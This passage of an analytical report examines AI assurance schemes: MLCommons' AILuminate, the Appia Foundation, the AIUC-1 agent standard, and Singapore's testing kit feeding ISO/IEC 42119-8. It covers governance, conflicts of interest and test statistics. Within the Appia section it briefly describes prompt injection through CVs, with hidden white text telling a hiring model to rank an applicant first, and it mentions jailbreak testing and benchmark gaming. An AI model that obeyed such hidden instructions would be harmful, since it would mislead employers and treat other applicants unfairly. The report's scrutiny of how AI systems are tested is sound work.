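MLCommons could also make the official grades easier to check without giving developers the current test. When it replaces a set of prompts, it could publish the old set and the old evaluator so that outsiders could look for mistakes in past grades. Its contracts with the prompt suppliers reserve its right to publish the prompts. For current grades, MLCommons could give an independent laboratory confidential access to rerun a few tests each year. The laboratory would publish only whether its results matched.

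### The Global Assurance Program

In February 2026 MLCommons announced a plan to turn AILuminate into a regular service for businesses, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It argued that existing standards for managing AI, such as ISO/IEC 42001, tell organisations what procedures to have but provide no measurements to show that a model's risks are acceptable. The AILuminate Global Assurance Program would have three parts:

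- **Benchmarking as a Service** would let developers run practice and official tests as part of their preparations for a release.
- **A risk label** would summarise the results for buyers and other non-specialists.
- **A global framework** would help organisations to build versions for particular languages, regions and industries.

The announcement encouraged organisations to use the benchmarks and labels when choosing suppliers. It described no role for outside laboratories and no accreditation for the people who run the official tests. MLCommons would therefore own the test, run it and issue the label. In the US cryptography programme, by contrast, accredited laboratories do the testing and government staff review their reports.

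Much of the plan still appeared unfinished months later. In June 2026 developers still had to fill in a form on MLCommons' benchmark page to inquire about testing. The page showed the five grades but no risk label, and offered results only in English and French, with Hindi in development. In October *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* described moving that benchmark to the new service as part of the next phase. MLCommons may already be offering the service to selected customers, but the public would still have no label to rely on.

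Tests for agents are also taking time. MLCommons had said that in 2025 it would announce a timeline for testing them. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a team that is still developing an evaluation standard for agents. Until that standard is ready, an AILuminate grade will cover only what a chatbot writes in one reply, not what an agent does with a customer's files or money. MLCommons is also helping to draft ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned international standard.

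### Companies that help to write their own test

Google has several roles in AILuminate. It employs one of the working group's chairs, backs the assurance programme, and makes models that the benchmark grades. Its Gemma 2 9B is small and open enough to qualify as a reference model, so it could help set the pass mark for Google's competitors. None of this suggests that anyone altered a grade, but a sceptical buyer would want to know how MLCommons prevents it.

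MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation and its mission, which is to accelerate AI development that benefits society. It adds that an open process defines the tests, several outside suppliers write the prompts, and it intends to analyse the results for fairness. It also believes companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. That seems too optimistic, especially if the risk label succeeds, because a company that could lose a large contract over a Fair rating would have a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

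The safeguards work best against favouritism towards one company. Google's competitors can join the working group and would object to a rule that obviously helped Google. They have much less reason to object to a rule that makes the test easier for everyone. The reference system makes this problem worse, because the industry's own models determine what counts as Good. Civil society groups can also join the working group, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the public had no formal comment period on the hazard rules.

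Companies also had some influence over which results appeared. For the first release, MLCommons selected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them, and let sponsors choose whether to be included. Sponsors it had not selected could therefore avoid a public grade if they expected a bad one. MLCommons then worked with the companies to choose one advanced and one cheaper model from each. It would be fairer to choose the models by their number of users and publish every result.

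MLCommons has rules against gaming the test. A company may not teach its chatbot to refuse whole topics from the hazard list just to raise its score. The product it advertises must have the same model, instructions and filters as the one MLCommons tested. A company that breaks the rules could lose the right to use the AILuminate name, face a public correction or be permanently banned. MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. Having to ban a company that helps to fund it would be a hard test of MLCommons's independence.

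### How independent the reliability review is

UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit safety research organisation, worked with members of the AILuminate working group to assess the benchmark's reliability. According to MLCommons, they developed a method called B2 ("Benchmarks' Benchmark"). McGregor and colleagues later published a similar method, BenchRisk, which appears to build on B2, since it lists many of the same numbered faults. They used it to score 26 AI benchmarks on how well their designers had guarded against 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users.

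BenchRisk gives each fault a severity from 0 to 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Precautions then reduce the severity or likelihood. For example, a developer that can run a test as often as it likes may learn how to beat it, a fault with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate did not allow testing on demand, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), and AILuminate earns the difference of 0.56 points. It could lose those points if Benchmarking as a Service lets developers take the official test whenever they want.

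AILuminate came first with an average of 74 out of 100, ahead of 61 for the private version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Its trial version had scored only 41. The full scores for version 1.0 were:

| Quality | Score |
|---|---|
| Intelligibility: users can understand the results | 86 |
| Consistency: the scores do not vary too much | 81 |
| Correctness: the scores are not biased | 77 |
| Longevity: the test stays useful over time | 75 |
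| Comprehensiveness: the test covers what users expect | 51 |

Most of the other benchmarks scored below 30 for longevity, largely because academics had published their questions so that others could repeat the work. AILuminate's secrecy therefore earned it points. McGregor and colleagues recognise the trade-off and do not recommend that every research benchmark become secret, but they think benchmarks need these protections when people use them for real decisions.

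The review is not fully independent of AILuminate. McGregor helped write AILuminate's technical paper while at UL Research Institutes, and several of his BenchRisk co-authors also contributed to AILuminate. They built their first list of faults from problems that the MLCommons team had found in its own benchmark. They acknowledge that the order in which they examined the benchmarks probably biases the scores, partly in favour of the early ones and partly against them. For three benchmarks, apparently including AILuminate, the benchmark's own authors entered the answers and the BenchRisk team confirmed them. Benchmark authors need not provide evidence that they follow the practices they claim.

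The scores also involve considerable judgement. When five reviewers separately assessed another benchmark, BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 possible precautions. BenchRisk is a useful list of what can go wrong, and AILuminate's high score means its designers claim to have dealt with many of those problems. The reviewers did not rerun the official test or check a new sample of the evaluator's verdicts, so the score does not show that any chatbot deserved its grade.

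### When a grade is wrong

MLCommons invites anyone who finds a bug or questions an official score to email it. It does not describe an independent appeals panel, so the organisation that issued the grade also handles the complaint. New versions of the benchmark can correct faults in the prompts, and companies must label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

A customer who buys a chatbot because of its grade has little protection if the grade is wrong. MLCommons provides the benchmark without warranty and disclaims liability for losses from using it, including losses caused by MLCommons's own negligence. An insurer or government that wanted to rely on the risk label would probably need a separate contract making someone responsible for mistakes.

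## The Appia Foundation: assessment criteria written by industry members

The Appia Foundation plans to publish only the criteria that other organisations would use to assess AI systems, whereas MLCommons writes a test, runs it and issues the grade. Linux Foundation (2026) announced Appia on 17 June with thirteen initial members, and described it as a "connecting layer" between international standards, which set general requirements, and assessments of particular systems.

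The members come from most parts of the AI supply chain:

- Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply models, computing platforms or chip designs.
- Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their own products and services.
- Nemko and Naaia work on testing, assessing and certifying AI systems.
- Armilla AI insures them.

Anthropic and Meta were not on the list. Google and OpenAI both described the project as work on AI safety, so Appia might eventually write criteria for a test like HelpCheck. Most of the other members talked about regulation and customers' trust. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company helped found Appia partly so that third parties could check conformity and produce evidence that others can reuse.

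### A ready-made legal structure

Appia is a project of the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), which also hosts C2PA. JDF gives each project its own legal compartment, called a series, inside a company registered in Delaware. JDF's *Start a Project* explains that this lets the project collect money and hold copyrights without setting up a new organisation. JDF checks that projects respect its nonprofit status and policies, but does not run the projects. According to JDF's *FAQ*, only a project's steering committee can change its copyright and patent terms, not JDF or the Linux Foundation.

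Projects sign the Joint Development Foundation's standard agreements without altering them. An older edition of its *Membership Agreement*, which a small project on patent data adopted, shows how the agreements divide power. Appia has the same three membership tiers, though it may have signed a later edition.

| Tier | Working groups | Votes under the older agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Steering member | Any | Votes in working groups and normally has a seat on the steering committee |
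| General member | Any | Votes in working groups only |
| Contributor | Those the steering committee chooses | Has no vote when consensus fails |

Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs three quarters of the eligible votes. Each company has one vote, unless it has missed too many meetings. A working group approves its draft and sends it to the steering committee, which makes the final decision. The steering committee also controls use of the project's trademark.

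If all thirteen initial members of Appia had seats on the steering committee and attended regularly, a contested specification would need ten votes, so any four members could block it. Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could do so together, as could any four of the six companies that use AI in their products. Nemko, Naaia and Armilla could not, because they would have only three votes. With fewer steering members, each vote would count for more.

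Each working group also chooses its copyright and patent terms from a list. One copyright option gives the project ownership of the combined text. Another requires contributors to release their work under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit. The Trust over IP Foundation's *Working Group Charter*, a template from another standards group, makes the Creative Commons option its default. The patent options include a royalty-free licence for any patent that a company would have to infringe to follow the specification. A participant can exclude a patent from this licence, but must give notice before the steering committee adopts the text.

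Appia says that its specifications will be free to use, but some will refer to ISO/IEC standards, which an assessor may also need and would have to buy.

This structure is poorly suited to held-out test items. Under the older agreement, nothing that members share in a working group is confidential, although they need approval to make it public. If a working group wrote secret prompts for HelpCheck, OpenAI and Google could see them before anyone tested their models, so the assessors or another organisation would have to write and keep the prompts.

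### The route to ISO/IEC

JDF has been able to propose its projects' specifications as international standards since May 2020, according to the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation recognized as an ISO/IEC JTC 1 PAS submitter* (2020). PAS stands for "publicly available specification", and JTC 1 is the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology. JDF's first submission was OpenChain, a specification for managing open-source licences.

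Appia's steering committee would first vote on whether to send a specification down this route. JDF would then handle the submission. According to Newberry (2023), in *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission*, JDF is selective about what it submits because it values its status as one of about fifteen approved submitters. National standards bodies would vote on the text using the same ballots as for other ISO/IEC standards.

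The PAS route would give Appia's members more control than taking the same ideas to an ordinary ISO/IEC committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 guarantees that the resulting standard will not diverge from the submitted document without the submitter's consent. If several countries thought a criterion was too lenient, they could ask for a change or vote against the whole specification, but they could not tighten the criterion over the submitter's objection.

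### What the specifications will contain

Appia divides its specifications into two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" covers what a system or organisation has to do, and "Assessment Enablement" covers how to check whether it has done so. The specifications will include testing criteria, evaluation guidelines and typologies of AI system components. A company would use only the modules that apply to its role.

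For example, a rule might prohibit a hiring tool from disadvantaging women. In a hypothetical Appia specification for that rule, the first layer might require the tool to shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for equally qualified men. The second layer might specify how many applications to test, how to choose them, how to allow for chance and which records to keep.

The foundation launched before its specifications were ready. According to an unofficial copy of Appia's FAQ from June 2026, they were still being drafted, and Appia will form an advisory board from academia, government and civil society. One strand of work, on the EU's AI Act, began at the launch, according to *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic.

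The membership has grown since then. OPAQUE (2026), which sells technology for processing data securely, announced on 16 July that it had joined Appia. It also joined the Agentic AI Foundation and planned to offer its AI agent specifications there.

### Which evidence can pass downstream

Appia's most distinctive idea is "evidence pass-through". Once a supplier has shown that its component meets the relevant criteria, companies that build on the component can rely on that evidence instead of repeating the work. Each company remains accountable for its own part and for how it uses the component.

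Clubic illustrates the need for this with a hiring tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess applicants, a contractor connects it to the employer's personnel system, and the employer's staff configure it. When an auditor asks for evidence, or a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, each company may say another is responsible.

Suppose Larch supplies the language model and Alder, another invented company, uses it to build a tool that scores applicants. A retailer then buys the tool.

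| Evidence | Who produces it | Can the retailer rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| How Larch trained and secured the model | Larch | Yes, for the same version |
| How often the model gives harmful help | A laboratory that Larch hires | Only if Alder kept the tested instructions, filters and settings |
| How well the scores predict performance in a job | Alder | Partly, if the retailer's jobs and applicants are similar |
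| Whether the shortlists treat men and women equally | The retailer | No, it needs new evidence |
| Whether staff review the tool's rejections | The retailer | No, it needs new evidence |

The first row would save a lot of work. Thousands of companies may build on Larch's model, and few of them could inspect its training even if Larch let them. Larch would also no longer have to answer a different questionnaire for each customer.

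The second row is harder, because Alder can change how the model behaves without touching Larch's servers. It might replace the standing instructions, switch off a filter or connect the model to new tools. If Larch provides a copy of the model, Alder could also compress it to save money or retrain it on past hiring decisions. Any of these changes could make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request, and Larch's HelpCheck score would no longer apply to the model Alder sells.

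Two components can also each meet their own criteria but fail together. Larch's laboratory may have tested the model only on requests that users typed. Alder's tool gives the model CVs from applicants, who could hide instructions in them, such as white text telling the model to rank them first. Alder's document reader would be working correctly when it passed that text on. An assessor would find the problem only by testing the reader and the model together.

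Fairness also depends on the final setting. Suppose the tool gives women an average score 2 points lower than equally qualified men, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the retailer sets a cut-off that half of the men pass, about 42% of the women will pass, a ratio of 84%, which meets the invented 80% requirement. If only 5% of the men pass the cut-off, about 3.25% of the women will pass, and the ratio falls to 65%. Alder's report of a 2-point gap is accurate in both cases, but the retailer meets the requirement only in the first.

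Evidence passed downstream should therefore specify the exact version and the settings and uses it covers. The buyer should have to show that its use falls within those limits, and run new tests where it doesn't. Larch would also need to tell its customers when it updates the model.

TRACE, a specification that the Linux Foundation took over in August, could help the retailer confirm that Alder was running the version that the laboratory had tested. OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. It uses security features in computer chips to produce a signed record of the software, policies and tools that an AI system used. The record would not show whether the tool's decisions were fair. The technical work on TRACE takes place at the Coalition for Secure AI, a separate group, so Appia would have to coordinate with that group to use the same format.

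Evidence pass-through also makes the first assessment much more important. If a laboratory misses a fault in Larch's model, every company that relies on the laboratory's report will miss it too. Appia's launch announcement refers to suppliers that have "demonstrated conformity", which could mean anything from the supplier's own declaration to a certificate from an accredited body. Buyers should know which they are getting, and the specifications could require each piece of evidence to be labelled accordingly.

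### What Appia leaves to others

Appia says that meeting its specifications is "a technical result, not a legal status". It claims no regulatory authority and does not promise that a conforming system complies with the law. Even if Alder met every relevant criterion, a court could still find that its tool discriminated against women.

Appia commits only to writing criteria that others can use to build certification schemes. In June it deliberately left open whether it would develop or own schemes itself, and gave that decision to its steering committee. Some members already describe the work in terms of certification. For example, Dawson (2026) writes in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that the members are working to advance "trusted certification".

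If Appia became a scheme owner, companies whose products need certificates would help decide who could issue them and when to withdraw them. Leaving the schemes to others would avoid that conflict, but some schemes could then apply the same criteria more strictly than others. One might accept Larch's own declaration where another required an assessment by an accredited laboratory. Both would probably advertise their certificates as based on Appia's criteria. The steering committee could prevent this by licensing the Appia name only to schemes that meet minimum rules for assessors, complaints and withdrawn certificates.

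The older JDF agreement gives customers little protection if a criterion is wrong. Members provide their contributions without warranty, and whoever uses a specification accepts the entire risk. A certification scheme would have to add its own rules on who investigates a failure and who compensates the people it harmed.

### Companies that write their own criteria

Clubic objects that Appia's founders are writing rules they will have to follow. But the members do not all want the same rules. Google and OpenAI would benefit from criteria that require little of model developers and leave most of the testing to their customers. Siemens and Mastercard have reason to want the opposite, since they may have to answer for products that contain other companies' models. This could keep the criteria for models reasonably demanding, though all of these companies would save money if the assessments were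 cheap and easy to pass.

The assessors have a different conflict of interest. Nemko would gain work from criteria that require outside assessment, especially if the criteria suited its existing methods. This incentive might make the criteria stricter, or just more expensive to meet. Both Nemko Digital and Appia present early membership as a chance to shape the criteria while they are still being developed.

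Armilla loses money when a system it insures causes a covered loss, so it should want criteria that predict failures. But this incentive applies only to harms that lead to claims. If the retailer's tool unfairly rejects a woman, she may never learn that a computer scored her application, and Armilla would then pay nothing.

Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said at the launch that people affected by AI decisions about loans, schools and jobs deserve criteria that hold up to scrutiny. None of the thirteen initial members represents those people.

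One reply is that a framework written by a single company could be worse. *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework*, a trade-press article, argues that any large company working alone would probably have produced a self-interested framework, whereas the Linux Foundation offers rivals a neutral place to work. As at MLCommons, including rivals guards against rules that favour one company, but the Linux Foundation has no vote on whether the criteria are strict enough to protect job applicants.

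Appia also opens its working groups to all members. A university or civil rights group that joined could propose a harder test and see drafts early. It would still need staff time and possibly a membership fee, since Joint Development Foundation lets each project set its own dues. Appia's FAQ invites newcomers to join as general or contributing members. Under the older agreement, neither tier includes a seat on the steering committee, which could reject the harder test after the working group approved it and would also hear any appeal.

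People outside the member organisations can take part as invited experts, but they must first sign an agreement. The older edition of this agreement forbids them to share unpublished drafts for up to five years. An expert who thought a criterion had been weakened could therefore object inside the group but might be unable to warn the public.

Public specifications are a stronger safeguard because anyone will be able to compare the criteria with the law or try them on a real product. For example, a researcher could show that a hiring tool met every criterion and still rejected women unfairly. But by then, companies may have written the specification into contracts and paid for assessments, which would make it expensive to change. Appia could avoid much of this problem by publishing drafts for comment and answering the main objections in writing before the final vote.

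The advisory board could bring in people missing from the membership, but its influence will depend on what powers it gets, which Appia had not yet described in June. The older agreement does not mention an advisory board, so under those rules the board's members could advise the steering committee but not outvote it. Appia could let the board publish its advice and delay a specification until the steering committee has replied. Appia would have to reserve voting seats for people with no financial interest in the result to give the public a real share of control.

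Regulators can also refuse to accept Appia's criteria, the only check that does not depend on the members' goodwill. But this works only if a regulator has enough technical staff to judge the criteria or write better ones. A regulator without such staff may adopt Appia's text because nothing else is detailed enough to use.

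## AIUC-1: a standard owned by one company and checked by outside auditors

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, handles almost every role itself, whereas Appia's members have so far left certification to others. AIUC writes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, tests agents against it, approves the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. It launched the standard in 2025, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits.

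### Who controls the text

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that coordinates financial regulators), calls AIUC-1 a "private assurance standard". AIUC publishes the requirements in an online registry with a history of changes. The filing reprints them but includes no licence for copying or adapting the text. Unless AIUC grants one elsewhere, rivals may not reuse the standard's wording.

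AIUC had help with the standard from the law firm Orrick and two nonprofits, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, according to Schellman (2026), an audit firm that sells AIUC-1 audits. A consortium of security chiefs from large companies also took part. It had more than 60 members in February 2026, and Sensiba later put the number at more than 250. Many of these companies buy AI agents, so their security chiefs have a reason to want a demanding standard. But AIUC's filing describes no vote or veto for the consortium or anyone else outside AIUC, and no plan to transfer the standard to a wider body.

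Having one owner makes revision quick. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that AIUC reviews the standard every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, AIUC added controls for agents that speak and merged two requirements into others. But two agents certified in the same year may have met different rules, so a buyer needs to know which version applied.

AIUC is also a startup and may not last. Mindgard reports that AIUC raised $15 million in its first funding round. A company that bought AIUC would get the standard's text, name and test scenarios. AIUC doesn't sell agents, but a buyer might, and would then control a test that its own products had to pass.

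### What the standard requires

AIUC-1 applies to agents, such as a customer service bot that can issue refunds, not to the frontier models inside them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, an entry for a company that makes such bots, describes the certificate as covering a specific AI system or product. AIUC argues that testing the underlying model cannot show whether a company has its agent under control, because the agent's instructions, tools and permissions matter too.

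The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in force, though some are optional:

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect malicious instructions in the agent's inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful replies and replies on subjects outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from inventing facts or misusing its tools |
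| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Most requirements call for evidence that a safeguard exists, and some also call for a test of whether it works. AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. A company would show the settings that limit the agent to approved tools, the caps on its transactions and the records of its past actions. A tester would then try to make the agent do something it shouldn't.

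The requirements on society, which come closest to the usual concerns of AI safety, are among the weakest. A company has to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but no outside test specifically covers either. The company must also vet its model's supplier, but those checks cover data handling, security and legal compliance. This may be enough for an agent that processes invoices, but the certificate is poor evidence of how much the underlying model could help a terrorist.

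### From application to certificate

Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents for audit and advisory work, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May. Schellman was its auditor. The usual process has four steps:

1. **Scope.** The company and its auditor decide which agent the certificate will cover and review how it works.
2. **Audit.** The auditor examines the agent's code, settings and logs, and checks them against the requirements.
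3. **Testing.** AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents.
4. **Decision.** AIUC reviews the auditor's findings and its own test results, then issues the certificate.

Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI. Sensiba says companies with that certificate have a head start on AIUC-1 because some of the same controls count toward both standards.

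AIUC-1's requirements for outside tests don't specify a pass rate, so a Fieldguide customer who hears of "thousands of scenarios" doesn't know how many the agent was allowed to fail. Under those requirements alone, an agent that failed 30 of 3,000 scenarios and one that failed none might both qualify. AIUC tells banks that any outside assessment should be open about its methods, findings and limitations, so a bank could reasonably ask AIUC for the same details about its own certificates.

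AIUC decides who may audit companies against AIUC-1. Sensiba received provisional approval in the summer of 2026, then audited the customer service company Cresta while AIUC watched. It became a fully accredited auditor in November. Watching a real audit is a better check than reading an application, but AIUC is less independent than a separate accreditation body such as ANAB, which accredits Schellman to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. If Schellman or Sensiba thought AIUC's tests were too easy, it would have to criticise the company that lets it sell the audits to say so.

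Auditors also advise the companies they audit. Sensiba says on its sales page that the auditor works with applicants throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps, and Schellman offers "certification guidance". Telling Fieldguide that it lacks a limit on transactions is a normal part of an audit, but if Schellman designed the limit and then approved it, it would be checking its own work. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article by the firm's chief executive, also warns about evaluators who help to design the controls they review.

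### Retesting and expiry

AIUC-1 requires outside tests at least every three months. They cover:

- attacks on the agent, such as hidden instructions and jailbreaks
- harmful replies
- replies outside the agent's intended subjects
- any further risks on the company's own list
- invented facts
- unauthorised use of tools.

The standard calls for companies to appoint expert third parties for most of these tests, and AIUC currently carries out the technical evaluations. AIUC is independent of the agent's developer, but it owns the standard, and it both wrote a requirement for regular testing and does the testing.

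Fieldguide's list of risks also affects what AIUC tests for. If Fieldguide left a risk off the list, AIUC might not test for it unless the auditor noticed.

Quarterly testing suits products that change often. Unlike a FIPS certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate stays valid while the agent changes, so the developer can fix a fault immediately. But the developer could also replace the underlying model the day after a test and run the new version for almost three months before anyone outside tested it. AIUC-1 requires the developer to approve such changes and test them internally. For banks, AIUC also recommends a fresh assessment of the affected parts after any new model, tool or permission.

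AIUC reassesses each certified agent every year. Its filing refers to separate rules on recertification and does not state whether failing a quarterly test would suspend the certificate. The standard advises companies to assign someone to each fault the security tests find and to set a deadline based on its severity, which suggests that a failure normally leads to repairs first. A buyer would want to know how long the certificate stays valid if the repairs don't work.

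Buyers can look for certified companies in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. In June, the Alliance announced that companies already in the registry could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The mark will be reliable only if AIUC reports lapsed certificates promptly and the Alliance removes the corresponding marks.

### What the accountants add

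In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, joined with AIUC to offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organizations claim the combined offering is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

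SOC 2 is an older examination of how a company protects the data and services its customers rely on. An accounting firm compares the company's controls with criteria that the AICPA publishes, then gives its opinion in a report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report, which Fieldguide had, also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. For Alder's hiring tool, a SOC 2 examiner might check that employees who leave the company lose access to applicants' records, while an AIUC-1 tester would check whether an applicant could trick the tool into revealing someone else's record.

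The accountants bring rules about independence and quality that AIUC would struggle to build alone. For example, an accounting firm may not hold shares in a company whose controls it examines, and another firm has to review the quality of its work every three years. A firm that breaks the rules can face discipline from its profession as well as from AIUC. According to the New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA, 2025), the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart argue in a report that these standards put accountants in a unique position to build trust in AI. They also urge accountants to help develop the criteria for judging AI. Accountants would earn new income from this work, so these arguments call for some caution.

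Auditors can follow the profession's rules without understanding how AI models behave. A reviewer from another accounting firm can check that Sensiba kept proper evidence about an agent's refund limit, but may not know whether AIUC's attacks on it were difficult enough. Desai, whose firm profits from both kinds of examination, similarly writes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while auditors understand governance and evidence, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

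The accountants' independence rules also don't apply to AIUC itself, which is not an accounting firm. Two weeks after the announcement, Sensiba still described AIUC as the body that accredits auditors and runs the technical tests. The partnership therefore seems to have strengthened the audit of controls, which outsiders already carried out, and left the testing and the final decision with AIUC.

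The combined offering may still spread quickly, because many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. Early users of AIUC-1 include companies that handle financial records. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, which automates accounting work, announced its certificate in November.

### Whether insurance keeps certificates honest

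AIUC's insurance business gives it a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies and insures an unsafe agent that then causes a loss, it may have to help pay. Claims could also improve the standard, because AIUC would learn from them which failures cost money and could add tests for those failures at the next quarterly revision. Armilla, the insurer that belongs to Appia, has a similar incentive but no comparable control over the criteria.

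AIUC also earns more if it certifies more agents, and the two incentives can conflict. Suppose it charges $20,000 for a certificate and $25,000 a year for insurance. A weak agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, so its expected claims are $50,000. (All these figures are invented.) AIUC would lose $25,000 on average by insuring that agent for a year, but would gain $20,000 by certifying it. If a fraction *s* of weak agents buy the insurance, the average profit from certifying one is

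$20,000 − $25,000 × *s*.

AIUC would make money from weak agents unless more than 80% of them bought its insurance. It would have even less incentive to be strict if it sold policies for a larger insurer that paid most of the claims. It would have more incentive if a well-known failure put customers off all of AIUC's certificates. That could cost AIUC far more than one claim, but only if the public learned that the agent was certified and that better testing would have caught the fault.

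No published evidence yet settles which incentive is stronger. AIUC's filing has no figures on insurance claims or on how many certified agents it insures. The most useful comparison would be between claims involving certified agents and claims involving similar uncertified agents. AIUC could give the data to an independent actuary without naming any customers.

The standard itself contains a small example of the conflict of interest. It requires companies to plan for security breaches, harmful replies and costly hallucinations, with help from lawyers, publicists or insurers as needed. The advice is sensible and insurance is optional, but AIUC itself sells insurance.

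AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says it made its recommendations to the Financial Stability Board vendor-neutral for that reason. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to AIUC-1, because AIUC runs the technical tests behind every certificate. If its test scenarios miss a kind of attack, they will miss it at every certified company, including Fieldguide and BlackLine, and the resulting insurance claims could arrive at the same time.

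Requiring every certified agent to carry AIUC's insurance would make leniency more expensive for AIUC, which in the example above would lose $5,000 on each weak agent it certified. But the requirement would also force companies to buy insurance from the organisation that decides whether they pass. A safer arrangement would let companies buy from any insurer and give those insurers access to the full test results, so that insurers with other people's money at stake could check AIUC's work.

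## International and US standards bodies: from national drafts to ISO/IEC

AIUC can revise its standard every quarter because nobody outside the company has to agree, while ISO and IEC need the agreement of many countries. Their joint subcommittee for AI, SC 42, is working on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a specification for testing generative AI. Singapore proposed the specification and also publishes its own free testing guidance. Comparing the guidance with the specification shows how a national text changes on its way to an international body.

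### Singapore's free guidance

In 2023 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, released the AI Verify toolkit, which tests whether older kinds of AI are fair and robust and make decisions that people can explain. IMDA also set up a nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, which helped MLCommons with AILuminate. The Foundation now has more than 200 members, and its top tier includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

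Chatbots needed different tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), a report on a trial of real AI products, described requests for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit testers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), partly a response to those requests, covers five risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to defeat an application's safeguards. An earlier version covered only four, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, and IMDA then added biased decisions. More than 60 companies commented on the draft.

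The kit is voluntary and comes with an open implementation called Moonshot. For content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context, the kit recommends AILuminate. But Moonshot judges responses to AILuminate's prompts with Llama Guard 2, an open model, while MLCommons uses its own secret evaluator, so a company that runs the test in Moonshot doesn't get an official AILuminate grade.

### What the proposal kept

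SC 42's working draft is not public, but *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from the British standards body BSI, gives the proposal that countries voted on.

| Part of the test | Singapore's Starter Kit | Proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Applications built on language models | Generative AI that takes in text and produces text |
| Risks | Five, with tests for each | Examples such as bias, toxicity and data leaks |
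| Methods | Benchmarks, red teaming and tests of individual components | Mainly red teaming, with links to benchmarks |
| Number of prompts | At least 30–50 for a narrow topic, 100–200 for a wider one | No minimum |
| Test items | Recommends particular benchmarks | Recommends none |
| Software | Moonshot | Mentions Moonshot and Inspect as examples |

Red teaming means probing a system for weaknesses, adapting each attempt to what the tester has learned. The proposal limits it to attacks through prompts, which excludes attacks such as poisoning the training data. Benchmarks may have become more important since the vote. MLCommons, which is helping to write the document, says it addresses what makes a benchmark useful, and Singapore's announcement in April 2026 put benchmarking first.

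The general approach has therefore survived better than the details. The proposal is for a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" without figures such as a minimum number of prompts. The kit already had no universal pass mark, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a bot that answers customer enquiries.

Leaving out the numbers makes agreement easier, but it also allows weak tests. Suppose a laboratory runs HelpCheck with 50 random prompts, the kit's suggested minimum for a narrow topic. A chatbot that gives harmful help 2% of the time, at least twice what HelpCheck allows, would still have about a 36% chance of answering all 50 without giving harmful help (0.98⁵⁰). With 12,000 prompts, it would almost certainly fail. A specification that set no minimum number of prompts would allow both tests.

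The kit estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. It would take about 92,000, because 10,000 prompts would produce at least one such failure only 63% of the time. IMDA can correct this in its next version, whereas correcting a published ISO/IEC document would take another round of committee work. But experts from dozens of countries would have had more chances to catch the mistake before publication.

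### Stages and votes

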